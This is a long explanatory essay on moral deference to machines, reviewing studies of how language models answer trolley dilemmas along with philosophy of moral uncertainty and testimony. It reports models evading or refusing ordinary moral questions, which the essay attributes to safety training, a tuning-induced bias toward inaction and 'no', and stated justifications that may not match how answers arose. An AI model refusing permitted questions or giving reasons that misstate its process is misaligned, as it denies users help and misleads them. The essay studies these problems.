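People defer morally to a robot when they know the facts and trust it about what they ought to do. Robinette's participants, who followed a robot towards an exit, trusted it about a fact instead. So did Holbrook's, although their decisions were about killing. The instructions had already settled the moral question by telling them to kill enemies and spare allies, and the robot only told them which group was in the building.

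The researchers could have turned the drone task into a test of moral deference by telling participants that a building certainly held four enemy fighters and one child, and having the robot recommend firing. Participants could not then have deferred to the robot on the grounds that it might have seen the picture better. But the researchers would have lost their measure of accuracy, because people disagree about whether firing would be right.

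One of Tossell's cadets drew the same distinction, calling the robot "useful for intel" but not something to trust for advice. Another wrote that a computer program doesn't know what is morally correct. Some other cadets changed their answers anyway, and very few said they did so just because the adviser told them to. Most justified their choices by citing the number of deaths or the duty to protect civilians. Those considerations may have persuaded them, or they may have found reasons afterwards for following the advice.

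In a real emergency, factual and moral advice would be hard to separate. Readers of the written switch case know that the trolley can't stop, the five can't escape and the lever will work, but a bystander at a real track couldn't be certain of any of this. If a machine with cameras along the line told her to pull the lever, she might reasonably assume the cameras showed that the five were trapped. She could then kill a man on the machine's advice without deferring to it on whether killing one to save five is right.

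For this reason, people might follow a machine more often at a real lever than in a written dilemma. Holbrook's results suggest that the risk of deferring is greatest when people doubt their own view of the situation and can't check the machine's. But his reversal rates of 58% and 67% come from a memory test that participants found hard, and don't measure how many people would give up a moral conviction.

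Moral advice may also have less room to change what people do. If 84% of people would press the button unprompted, as in the mouse experiment, advice to press it could raise that share by at most 16 percentage points. Advice against pressing could change many more decisions, and people would probably resist it less if they are as reluctant to cause harm on a machine's advice as Holbrook's participants were.

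## Do machines reason well about the trolley problem?

In tests from 2026, language models nearly always answered in favour of pulling the lever, and most gave the same answer when the wording changed. It is much less clear that they reach that answer by reasoning. Different models still give different answers about cases like the footbridge. When researchers trained one model to argue better, its answers became more consistent, but its moral judgment did not improve.

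### What the models answer

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports how five models answered 100 moral scenarios in April 2026. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Fifteen of the scenarios were trolley problems or close relatives. In the switch case, all five models called it permissible to pull the lever and labelled their own answer utilitarian. In the replies Madur reproduces, GPT-5.5 rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while Claude rated its confidence 3.

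The models agreed unanimously on 79 scenarios. Madur singled out the other 21 because at least one model dissented on each. They included versions of the footbridge case, torture to find a ticking bomb, and acts that break a taboo but harm nobody. On average, 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed on these scenarios. That is close to what coin tosses would give, but no scenario in this group could score above six, because even a four-to-one split leaves only six agreeing pairs. The average means that about 15 of the 21 had a single dissenter. If these scenarios have right answers, at least one model got each of them wrong, and someone who consults only one chatbot can't tell whether it is the dissenter.

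Agreement on the disputed scenarios rose to 6.7 pairs when Madur turned on the models' reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Some increase was likely anyway, because Madur had chosen these scenarios because the models disagreed on them. With reasoning on, one model disagreed with the others in each of four scenarios where they had been unanimous.

Takemoto (2024) found in *The moral machine experiment on large language models* that older models also broadly shared people's preference for saving more lives, but tended to apply it more strictly than people do. The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on dilemmas about self-driving cars.

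Verdicts like these can't show whether a model reasons well, because people dispute which verdict is right. But a model can reason poorly whichever verdict is right. Its answer may change with wording that makes no moral difference, or stay the same when an important detail changes. The model may be repeating what its training text says about a famous case, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer.

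### Answers that depend on the wording

ChatGPT's contradictory answers in December 2022 were an early example of sensitivity to wording. Later models looked steadier. Pfeffer and colleagues asked about pulling the lever and found that o1-mini, a 2024 model that reasons before it answers, nearly always answered yes, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, answered yes 41.5% of the time. When asked about pushing the man, o1-mini answered yes 40% of the time and GPT-4o never did. They concluded that ChatGPT had become more utilitarian as its logical abilities grew.

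Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, suspected that the prompt was responsible. The prompt had named the trolley problem without describing it, then asked "Should I pull the lever?" In March 2026, Himmelreich asked four OpenAI models the question 100 times in each of several wordings. One wording described the case instead of naming it, and another asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows how often each model said yes.

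| Model | Switch: named | Switch: described | Switch: "permissible?" | Footbridge: named | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4o evaded or refused the question in 69% of its replies to that wording, so its 14% doesn't show that it opposed pulling the lever. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training, which makes the model cautious when a user asks "Should I?" That can't be the whole explanation, because the described version apparently kept the same question and GPT-4o then said yes every time. The switch results no longer suggest that reasoning makes a model more utilitarian, because GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before it answers, said yes as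 often as o3-mini.

Some of these changes are easier to defend than others, because whether an act is permissible and whether someone should do it are different questions. Some of Chen and Xie's participants also answered them differently. A model could consistently answer that pushing the man is permissible but that someone should not do it. GPT-4o-mini's answers fit that position, but it also answered "yes" in the switch case when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its "yes" answers may be very weak evidence of any moral view.

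Describing the footbridge case instead of only naming it raised o3-mini's approval from 2% to 71%, though the change in wording should make no moral difference. Most of the rise came from o3-mini answering where it had previously refused, rather than changing its answer from no to yes. When the prompt only named the case, 86% of its replies were refusals.

GPT-4o's rate of yes answers to the original switch question also changed between dates, from 30% on 5 March to 14% on 14 March, though the prompt and model version were the same. There were 1,000 replies on the first date and 100 on the second, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed the safety filters around the model.

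### A bias towards doing nothing

Language models often favor inaction in moral dilemmas other than the trolley problem. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices or allow medically assisted suicide. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even where acting might have helped more people.

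The models also tended to answer "no", whatever that meant in context. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might say no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and no again when asked whether to stay on the call instead, thereby recommending both staying and leaving.

Researchers have to ask both questions to separate a bias toward inaction from a bias toward answering "no". Suppose a model answers "yes" to leaving 30% of the time and "yes" to staying 40% of the time, so that it recommends leaving in 60% of its answers to the second question. Averaged over the two wordings, it recommends leaving 45% of the time, a slight bias toward staying. The 30-point difference between the wordings comes from its bias toward "no". Researchers who asked only the first question would greatly overestimate the model's bias toward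 inaction.

Both biases appeared again in a second study, which compared the models with 474 new participants, and in a third, which used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. People's answers stayed fairly stable when the wording changed.

The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The version that Meta had tuned to be a helpful chatbot showed both biases. Neither bias appeared in the version without that tuning or in one that other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. So, at least in this family of models, the biases probably come from training a model to behave as companies and users think a chatbot should. That would make sense if raters see "no" as the safer reply.

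These results seem to clash with the models' readiness to pull the lever. The dilemmas differ in many ways, but the clash may arise because the models' training data contains a great deal about the switch case, where the usual answer is to act, and much less about any particular dilemma with a roommate. Someone who expects a chatbot to be utilitarian, as many of Myers and Everett's participants did, may get quite different advice than they expect on an ordinary problem.

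Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

Newer models may be better at ignoring such details. Madur's test included ten scenarios, each in two equivalent wordings, and each of the five models gave the same verdict for both wordings in at least nine scenarios. But ten pairs is a small sample, and a score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

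### The same answer to different cases

A model that gave the same answer to every dilemma would pass any test that only changed the wording, but it would fail one that changed something important. The best evidence on this comes from *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025), a study of whether courts could use language models as advisers. The researchers gave 41 trolley problems and similar dilemmas to o3-mini, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and collected at least 25 answers to each dilemma from each model. They compared these with people's answers from an online trolley game and earlier experiments.

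People chose to intervene, usually by sacrificing someone, 52% of the time on average, and the models did so 64% of the time. The gap was wider for the newer models. GPT-4 intervened 79% of the time and o3-mini 76%. GPT-3.5 supplied 60% of the models' answers, so it must have intervened about 54% of the time, about as often as people. Even where the averages were close, the models often differed from people on individual dilemmas.

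GPT-4's answers to the transplant case are better evidence of how it reasons than disagreement with the players of an online game, which isn't a mistake in itself. In the transplant case, a surgeon can save five dying patients by killing a healthy patient and transplanting the organs. GPT-4 consistently chose to do it, just as it consistently pulled the lever. A deontologist would see an important difference between the two cases. So would most utilitarians, because people would stop going to hospital if surgeons killed patients for their organs. GPT-4 seems to have considered only the number of lives saved and lost.

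Engel and colleagues added a line such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients" to dilemmas that had no lever. In the transplant case, that line could have made the surgery look like another switch case. But o3-mini, the newer model, refused to operate 72% of the time, so it did respond to the difference between the two cases. GPT-4 also reacted to the footbridge case, declining to choose about half of the time. The paper's figures for GPT-4's remaining answers don't add up, so it is unclear how often it would have pushed the man.

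### Telling a model which theory to use

Engel and colleagues then gave the models three different instructions: to treat human dignity as absolute and the number of lives saved as irrelevant, to save as many lives as possible, or to balance the two. The table shows how often each model intervened. The figures for GPT-3.5 are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | No instruction | Dignity is absolute | Balance | Save the most lives |
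|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 14% | 11% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 70% | 89% | 87% |
| o3-mini | 76% | 13% | 73% | 82% |

GPT-4 mostly didn't follow the instruction about dignity, while o3-mini did. GPT-3.5 intervened much less when given that instruction or the one about balance, but mainly because it declined to answer in 69% of cases with the dignity instruction and 80% with the balance instruction.

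Engel and colleagues also conclude that o3-mini ignored the instruction to balance, but this is harder to establish. The instruction said that dignity isn't absolute and that the number of lives should count, so someone who followed it carefully might still save the five in most of the dilemmas. No rate of intervention would prove that a model had weighed both sides.

With instructions like these, researchers can test whether a model follows the theory it was told to apply, without deciding which theory is true. GPT-3.5 failed such a test in the footbridge case because it always refused to push the man, even though it had been told to save as many lives as possible.

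In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) used the same approach more systematically. They asked three models to answer as a deontologist, a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist, who judges acts by the character they express. Each scenario came in three versions, and the researchers translated the answers into formal logic to look for contradictions. In the worst case, 78% of the pairs of answers they compared conflicted. But the models were small (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B), and none of the scenarios was a trolley problem. The three versions of a scenario also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the apparent contradictions may have been reasonable responses to different questions.

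A model that follows instructions is useful to a court that wants it to apply its country's law, but this doesn't help a user who wants to know what is right. If o3-mini can be instructed to produce arguments either for dignity or for saving more people, its answer mostly reflects the choice of instruction.

### Remembering the trolley

Models learn from decades of writing about the trolley problem by students and philosophers. Madur acknowledges that the five models may agree on the lever because they remember the usual answer. They disagree about the footbridge, which fits this explanation because the writers disagree about it too. The same results could also come from models that reasoned about both cases and found the footbridge harder.

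Inventing a new case can make copying less likely. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for car accidents. They tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share people's tendency to blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same crash. In their first study, run in 2023 with a story from earlier research, only GPT-4 blamed the driverless car more.

The third study, in November 2023, used a new story. A supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid a car that has suddenly changed lanes, goes out of control and kills a pedestrian. The table shows the average blame on a scale from 1 to 10.

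| Who judged | Human driver | Driverless vehicle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 259 people in China | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 |

The models can't have copied answers to a story nobody had published. Their answers could still reflect a general suspicion of driverless cars in their training text, so the experiment rules out only direct copying.

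It is also doubtful that the difference is a bias. The question about the driverless vehicle was how much to blame "the automated driving system and its manufacturer", while the other question was only about the driver. A company that designed and tested a vehicle may deserve more blame than a driver with a second to react. When Chu and colleagues asked about the driverless car alone in another of the studies, GPT-3.5 rated it less responsible than a human driver, and GPT-4 did so in two of the four accidents. GPT-4 did rate the car's actions as more harmful and less morally right, but only by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

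A better test for the trolley problem would keep the familiar wording but reverse the tracks, so that the trolley is heading for one person and pulling the lever would send it towards five. A model that still recommended pulling the lever would be repeating the famous answer. More generally, a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) call the facsimile problem. They recommend adversarial tests designed to detect this imitation.

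### Reasons that may not be the real ones

A model usually explains its answer, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached it. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat (2026) studied more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Some models systematically gave justifications that didn't fit the action they chose, as if a person had cited a duty never to kill and then pulled the lever.

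A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not what caused the answer. The experiments on wording come closer to identifying the cause. If swapping the order of two options changes a model's verdict, the order is part of the cause, and an explanation that mentions only dignity or the number of lives is incomplete. People can also be wrong when they report what influenced them, as in Krügel and colleagues' first trolley experiment.

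Researchers could test the explanations directly by editing a model's written reasoning before it gives its answer. Suppose the reasoning includes the argument that pushing the man would use him merely as a means, and the model answers that pushing him would be wrong. If researchers deleted that argument and the model still gave the same answer, the argument probably didn't produce it.

In Madur's test, turning on the reasoning mode changed a model's verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios and its stated ethical theory in 9% to 19%. The models seem to produce a verdict first and then a theory to fit it. Some of the difference is probably noise, though. When Madur asked a model the same question three times in the same mode, the theory varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios.

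In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) examined the written reasoning of six models and found that they switched ethical theories in more than half of consecutive steps. Switching isn't always a fault, since a thoughtful person might do the same while weighing the five lives against the wrong of killing. But the models were about 1.3 times as susceptible to persuasion when their reasoning was unstable, so some of the switching may reflect a lack of direction.

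### Would consistency justify trust?

There is more evidence in the models' favour than their steadier answers to reworded questions. Madur also varied details such as the race, religion or occupation of the people in ten scenarios. DeepSeek changed its verdict in three of the ten with reasoning off and in one with reasoning on, and turning reasoning on made no model worse. People also rate chatbots' moral explanations highly, and in one of Dillion and colleagues' studies they rated them above a professional ethicist's.

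Models can also recognize good arguments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) compared how Gemma-4 31B, a Google model, and three experts rated the quality of arguments. The model agreed with each expert about as closely as the experts agreed with one another.

Their main experiment tested whether learning to argue well would also improve a model's judgment. They had a smaller version, Gemma-4 4B, argue about dilemmas from classic novels. The model then compared its own arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it preferred. Reversing the order of two options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards.

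The model's moral judgment did not improve along with its consistency. When the researchers gave it everyday conflicts told from each side, it agreed with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (45.3% before training, 44.0% after). It became more likely to accept a questionable assumption in the user's account, and its accuracy at choosing the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. This was a small model, and a larger one might learn more from the same training. But De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also made the untrained model more consistent by putting four examples in the prompt. Even randomly chosen examples cut the reversals to 4.3%, so a model can become more consistent without learning anything about right and wrong.

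Inconsistency still counts against a model, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. But a consistent answer may still be a bad one. GPT-4o-mini always said yes to pulling the lever, but its answers stopped looking like a firm conviction when the meanings of "yes" and "no" were swapped.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticize existing tests for focusing mainly on whether a model's verdicts match people's. A more convincing test would combine changes that shouldn't affect the answer with changes that should. Researchers could rename the workers or reorder the options, and check that the answer stays the same. They could then add that the five have time to step off the track, or that the lever would send the trolley into all six people. Utilitarians and deontologists agree that nobody should pull the lever in either case, so researchers could score the answers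 without settling the original dilemma.

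## Is there a best choice for a machine to find?

A machine can find the best choice only if someone has set a standard for what makes one choice better than another. Navigation software, for example, can find the optimal route to the airport once the driver has decided whether she wants to save time or fuel, but she can't work out from traffic data which to prefer. In the switch case, the standard has to include how much worse it is to kill someone than to let someone die, and people who agree on all the facts still disagree about that.

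### A formula for the lever

Suppose that n people will certainly die if nobody touches the lever, and that pulling it will kill one person. Let killing one person count w times as much as letting one person die. Leaving the lever alone then costs n and pulling it costs w, so pulling is the better choice if

n > w.

Someone who sees no moral difference between killing and letting die has a w of 1. Someone with a w of 3 thinks killing one person is as bad as letting three die.

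As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, thought experiments like this one assume that people know exactly what their actions will do. At a real track, the brakes might recover. If the n people will die only with probability p, leaving the lever alone costs pn on average, and pulling it is better if

pn > w.

The table gives the answers when five people are on the track.

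| Weight of killing | Five deaths certain (pn = 5) | Five deaths with probability 0.5 (pn = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | Pull | Pull |
| w = 3 | Pull | Do not pull |
| w = 10 | Do not pull | Do not pull |

The state of the brakes changes the answer only for the person whose w is 3. She should pull the lever if the chance of the five dying is above 3/5, or 60%. For someone with a w of 1, the threshold is 20%. Someone with a w of 10 should never pull the lever to save five people, even if they are certain to die, because it would take more than ten deaths to outweigh the killing.

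A machine may well estimate p better than a person can. Suppose a bystander with a w of 3 thinks the five have a 90% chance of dying, while a machine with data on thousands of brake failures puts the chance at 50%. By her own standard, she should accept the machine's estimate and leave the lever alone. But if two people agree that the five will certainly die, and one has a w of 3 and the other a w of 10, neither a better estimate of p nor a faster computer will settle their disagreement, because no measurement of the trolley or the track reveals w.

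A computer can check AI's recent mathematical proofs step by step, but it can't check an answer to the trolley problem that way. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks whose success is easy to verify and how well it performs on open-ended ones.

A clever machine could still help people think about w. It could show someone who would pull the lever but not push the man that her w is below 5 in one case and above 5 in the other. She might decide that she had been inconsistent and settle on one w. She might also reply that using a man's body to stop a trolley is worse than killing him as a side effect, so w should be higher on the footbridge. Either response would make her consistent, and the machine would need a further moral argument to choose between them. Even a very good argument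 would have to start from moral premises, which people could also dispute.

People don't always need to agree on w to agree on what to do. If a thousand people are certain to die unless someone pulls the lever, everyone whose w is below 1,000 should pull it. The switch case is hard partly because it involves so few people that ordinary differences in moral opinion can change the answer.

### A ban that no number fits

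No finite w can represent an absolute ban on killing. If w were a million, then by the formula, pulling the lever would be the better choice when it saved a million and one people, but someone who believes in the ban would still refuse.

We could try to represent the ban by making w infinite, but this causes trouble when it is uncertain whether pulling the lever will kill anyone. If the chance of killing someone is q, pulling is better when

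pn > qw.

If w is infinite, the right side is infinite for any q above zero. The ban would then forbid saving a thousand people even if the chance that somebody is on the side track were one in a billion, which few defenders of the ban would accept.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch discuss a similar difficulty in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008). In Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. He may be innocent, because he may not be doing it on purpose. On what Jackson and Smith call the threshold view, a ban on killing the innocent allows shooting him if the chance that he is innocent is low enough.

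Suppose the threshold for shooting a skier is a 5% chance that he is innocent. Two skiers are about to start separate avalanches, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent, so we may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 8%, so a plan to shoot both seems to break the rule. A deontologist could reply that we owe a separate duty to each skier and shouldn't add their risks together. That may be right, but she still has to choose the threshold. A machine could estimate the chance that a skier is innocent without determining how small that chance has to be for shooting to be permissible.

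### Utilitarians and ideal observers

A utilitarian will reply that there is a standard, and that w is 1, because death is just as bad for a person on the track whether someone caused it or allowed it. If that settles the value of w, the rest of the problem is predicting consequences, and a machine that predicts them better than we do can find a better choice than we can.

This is correct if utilitarianism is true. But setting w at 1 is itself a moral position, and removing bias and emotion from our thinking doesn't commit us to it. Someone can calmly accept that each death is equally bad for the person who dies and still think she has a special responsibility not to kill anyone herself. Whoever sets a machine's w at 1 has assumed the utilitarian answer to this disputed question before the machine calculates anything.

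Another way to find a standard is to imagine a perfect judge. The American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that a moral statement is a claim about how an "ideal observer" would react. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes this observer as knowing every non-moral fact and being able to hold all of them in mind at once. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise like a normal person.

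A machine could come closer than a person to several of these qualities, which may be why the idea of a perfectly rational machine judge is so appealing. But in the trolley problem, an observer who knew every non-moral fact would know only whether the five will die. Firth couldn't also require the observer to know the moral facts, or even which facts are morally relevant, because he was using the observer's reactions to define morality.

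The value of w therefore has to come from how the observer reacts. Two observers could know the same facts, have no stake in the outcome and be perfectly consistent, yet one could react as if w were 1 and the other as if it were 10. Nobody has shown that all normal people would agree if they knew enough and thought clearly enough, and philosophers who have thought about the switch case for decades still disagree. If people would agree under those conditions, a machine might be able to predict their shared reaction.

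### Thomson changes her mind

Thomson changed her answer without any new facts about the trolley. *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver, 2011) sets out and criticizes her 2008 argument, which adds a third option for the bystander. Besides letting the five die or turning the trolley onto the one man, he can turn it onto himself. Thomson argues that morality doesn't require him to sacrifice his own life, but that if he isn't willing to do so, he can't sacrifice the other man instead, so he may let the five die.

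She then returns to the usual case, where the bystander can't sacrifice himself. If he wouldn't have done so given the chance, he can't decently consider himself entitled to sacrifice someone else. Thomson thinks nearly all of us wouldn't. If he would have, the other man still hasn't agreed to die, and the bystander may permissibly do nothing instead. She concludes that he may not turn the trolley in either case, so we don't need to explain why we may pull the lever but not push the man, because we may do neither.

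Shaver objects that whether someone can feel entitled to do something is a poor guide to whether he may do it. Someone too selfish to accept a blackened toenail to save five lives could hardly feel entitled to blacken another person's toenail to save them, but Shaver thinks he would be required to. People with flawed characters can still do the right thing. Most people already knew that the man on the side track hadn't consented to die when they judged that the bystander was allowed to turn the trolley.

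The toenail example is a strong objection to the first half of Thomson's argument. The point about consent is weaker. Thomson argued that most people are wrong about the bystander, so their opinion alone can't refute her.

Shaver also suggests that a bystander who is unwilling to die could hand the decision to someone who would have been willing. A robot's willingness would mean little if it had nothing comparable to lose, even if its designers had made it ready to destroy itself to save five people. The man on the side track also still wouldn't have consented.

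Thomson still believed that the driver of the trolley must turn it, because a driver kills somebody whichever way he steers. On her view, a control system driving the trolley should therefore divert it, but a robot standing beside the track should not. A machine that only compared five deaths with one would make the same choice in both roles, so someone would have to set a different w in the formula for each.

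### Letting the user choose the standard

Giubilini and Savulescu propose an artificial moral adviser that applies the user's own moral standard, so it doesn't need to have the correct one built in. Their simplest example is a person who wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where a particular bin's contents will go. The software gathers these facts and recommends the bin that best fits her values. For a strict utilitarian, the adviser would go by expected utility alone, while for other users it would weigh expected utility against whatever else they cared about.

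The philosophical argument for such an adviser is that people often fail by their own standards. We lack time to collect information, fear makes a bad outcome seem more probable than it is, and prejudice can distort the judgments even of people who believe in equality. Software could correct some of these failings without imposing anyone else's morality. In the formula, the user provides w, and the machine estimates p and does the arithmetic. Its answer would be optimal by the user's standard, which is probably the most anyone can ask of a machine in the switch case.

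Many people couldn't state their w, so Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the software ask the user questions and work out her principles from her answers. It might ask whether she would pull the lever to save two people, then five, then twenty. If she said yes to five but no to two, her w would lie between 2 and 5. But she may not have a stable w. People give different answers to the switch and footbridge cases, and advice can change those answers, so her apparent w might depend on which questions the software asked first.

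An adviser of this kind could also lead people to revise their principles. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a user who asks for utilitarian advice and is told to give half her income to charity. She might give a third instead, or decide that utilitarianism demands too much and choose another theory. This is a good use of the machine's answer because she treats it as a consequence of her principles that she can accept or reject.

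But Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser wouldn't help anyone at the lever. To stop people using it for evil ends, they propose filters that would prevent it from recommending killing or stealing, and they say users should know that it "cannot advise about how and when to kill". They accept that killing is sometimes justified, and hope that later versions could recognize those rare cases. Until then, if the filters meant the adviser could never tell a bystander to pull the lever, they would bias it towards letting the five die, whatever weights she had given it. A panel of moral experts would choose the filters, so people would still set part of the standard.

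Current chatbots tend to recommend pulling the lever without first asking what the user values, so a user who doesn't share the moral standard behind the answer can easily mistake it for a calculation from the facts alone.

### Averaging over moral views

Perhaps a machine doesn't need the correct value of w if it can account for uncertainty about it. The online essay *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* distinguishes empirical uncertainty, such as how likely a nuclear war is to cause human extinction, from moral uncertainty, such as whether the wellbeing of future generations matters. In the lever formula, p expresses empirical uncertainty. Some philosophers think we should handle moral uncertainty similarly, by giving each moral view a probability and averaging across the views.

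Suppose a machine gives a 60% probability to a w of 1, 20% to a w of 3 and 20% to a w of 10. The average is

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.2.

If the five will certainly die, the machine should recommend pulling the lever, because 5 is greater than 3.2. If they have a 50% chance of dying, it should recommend leaving the lever alone, because 2.5 is less than 3.2. But if it used only the view with the highest probability, that w is 1, it would recommend pulling the lever in both cases. Averaging the views instead of acting on the most probable one therefore needs a justification.

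There is a deeper problem with the average. The calculation assumes that letting one person die is equally bad on every view and that the views differ only about how bad killing is. We could just as well assume that killing one person is equally bad on every view and that they differ about letting someone die. Killing then counts as 1, letting one person die counts as 1/w, and the average of 1/w is

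0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/10 ≈ 0.69.

With a 50% chance of five deaths, the badness of leaving the lever alone is now 2.5 × 0.69, or about 1.7, which is more than the badness of killing, so the machine should recommend pulling the lever. The facts and probabilities are the same, but the recommendation has reversed because we changed the unit for comparing the views.

The choice of unit matters even more for an absolute ban. If the machine assigns the ban a probability of 1%, the first method makes the average w infinite, so the machine should never recommend killing anyone. Under the second method, that 1% hardly affects the result. More computing power would speed up the calculation, but it wouldn't show which unit to use or how probable each view is.

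Harman (2015) rejects the whole approach and holds that people should do what morality actually requires, whatever they believe about it. Harman argues that if moral uncertainty changed what we ought to do, people convinced of a false moral view would be blameless when they acted on it, and they aren't. Harman may be right about blame, but this view does little to help a machine or a bystander trying to find out what morality requires.

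### Following an adviser who may know better

Even if nobody can calculate w, some people may judge moral questions better than others, and perhaps some machines will too. Philosophers disagree about whether we should simply defer to the better judges. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that answers moral questions, so that a man wondering whether to push someone off the footbridge could look up the answer. Many people, including Howell, feel that something is wrong with deferring to the app, even if it is reliable.

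Howell separates three kinds of deference, which correspond closely to the parts of the lever formula. Empirical deference concerns only facts, such as a machine's estimate of p, and seems unproblematic. In derivative deference, the adviser applies values the person already holds, which is like working out what the person's own w implies. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, and more so if the person doesn't know which values the adviser used. In foundational deference, the person adopts a new value because the adviser holds it, which amounts to accepting a new w. Howell considers this the most troubling kind.

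People who follow a chatbot's unexplained recommendation in the footbridge case can't easily tell which kind of deference this is, because the recommendation might reflect a value of w close to their own or a very different one.

The main argument for deferring to a moral expert is that it can prevent wrongdoing. David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that we have a duty to minimize our risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal, so deferring is sometimes required. If a woman judges hard cases correctly 70% of the time and her adviser does so 90% of the time, following the adviser cuts her risk of error from 30% to 10%. It would be strange for her to accept three times the risk of wronging someone just to make the decision herself.

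Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that we already rely on other people's moral judgment and are right to. An engaged couple might ask a friend whether it is fair to expect the richer parents to pay more for the wedding, because their own interest in the money could bias them. Someone who has often been treated unfairly may also recognize unfairness more readily, just as an experienced doctor sees things in an X-ray that a student misses.

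Some philosophers think this can't extend to machines. Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, an essay by the ethicist Nikolaj Møller, describes Robert Sparrow's 2021 argument that we should take moral advice only from someone with moral authority. Sparrow thinks we recognize that authority partly through a person's face, body language and tone of voice, which a machine lacks. Møller replies that we often judge authors to be wise from their books alone, and that good judgment matters more than authority. His reply is convincing about faces and voices, but we still need a way to tell whether a machine's judgment is good.

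We can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but Howell notes that checking a moral adviser's record seems to require already knowing the right answers. He thinks there are ways around this. We might test the adviser on questions we can answer and then trust it on harder ones, or rely on other people's word that it is reliable.

Testing the adviser on easier questions doesn't help much with the trolley problem. An adviser with a w of 1 and one with a w of 10 would both refuse to kill someone when nobody was in danger, and both would divert a trolley from a thousand people towards one. They could get perfect scores on every case that nearly everyone agrees about and still give opposite answers when five lives are at stake. Enoch's argument is sound if we know the adviser is more reliable about the disputed case, but an excellent record on undisputed cases doesn't show that.

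### What a correct answer leaves out

Critics of deference have a different worry, which would remain even if the machine were always right. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, argues that someone who accepts a moral answer without reasons may gain knowledge but not moral understanding. Hills defines this understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words, and work out the answer herself from the reasons, both in that case and in similar ones.

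Suppose a reliable chatbot tells a woman that she may pull the lever, and she believes it. She now has the right answer to the switch case, but she may have no idea whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five. If she understood why she may pull the lever, she could at least start to work out whether the same reason applied to the surgeon.

Hills also thinks that an act has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because it is good for business. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right may mean well, but Hills argues that he too does not act for those reasons. Howell adds that a person's moral beliefs should fit with her feelings and motives. Someone who learns from an app that she should help the poor may believe it without being moved to help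 anyone.

It is less clear how much should follow from this. In an earlier paper that Sliwa quotes, Hills wrote that it "is unacceptable" for mature adults to refuse to think through moral questions themselves. By 2013, Hills held the milder view that trusting moral testimony is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable, and that people with poor judgment may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding. But it denies that we would understand more by ignoring a reliable source, since a person who hears the right answer can still ask why it is right.

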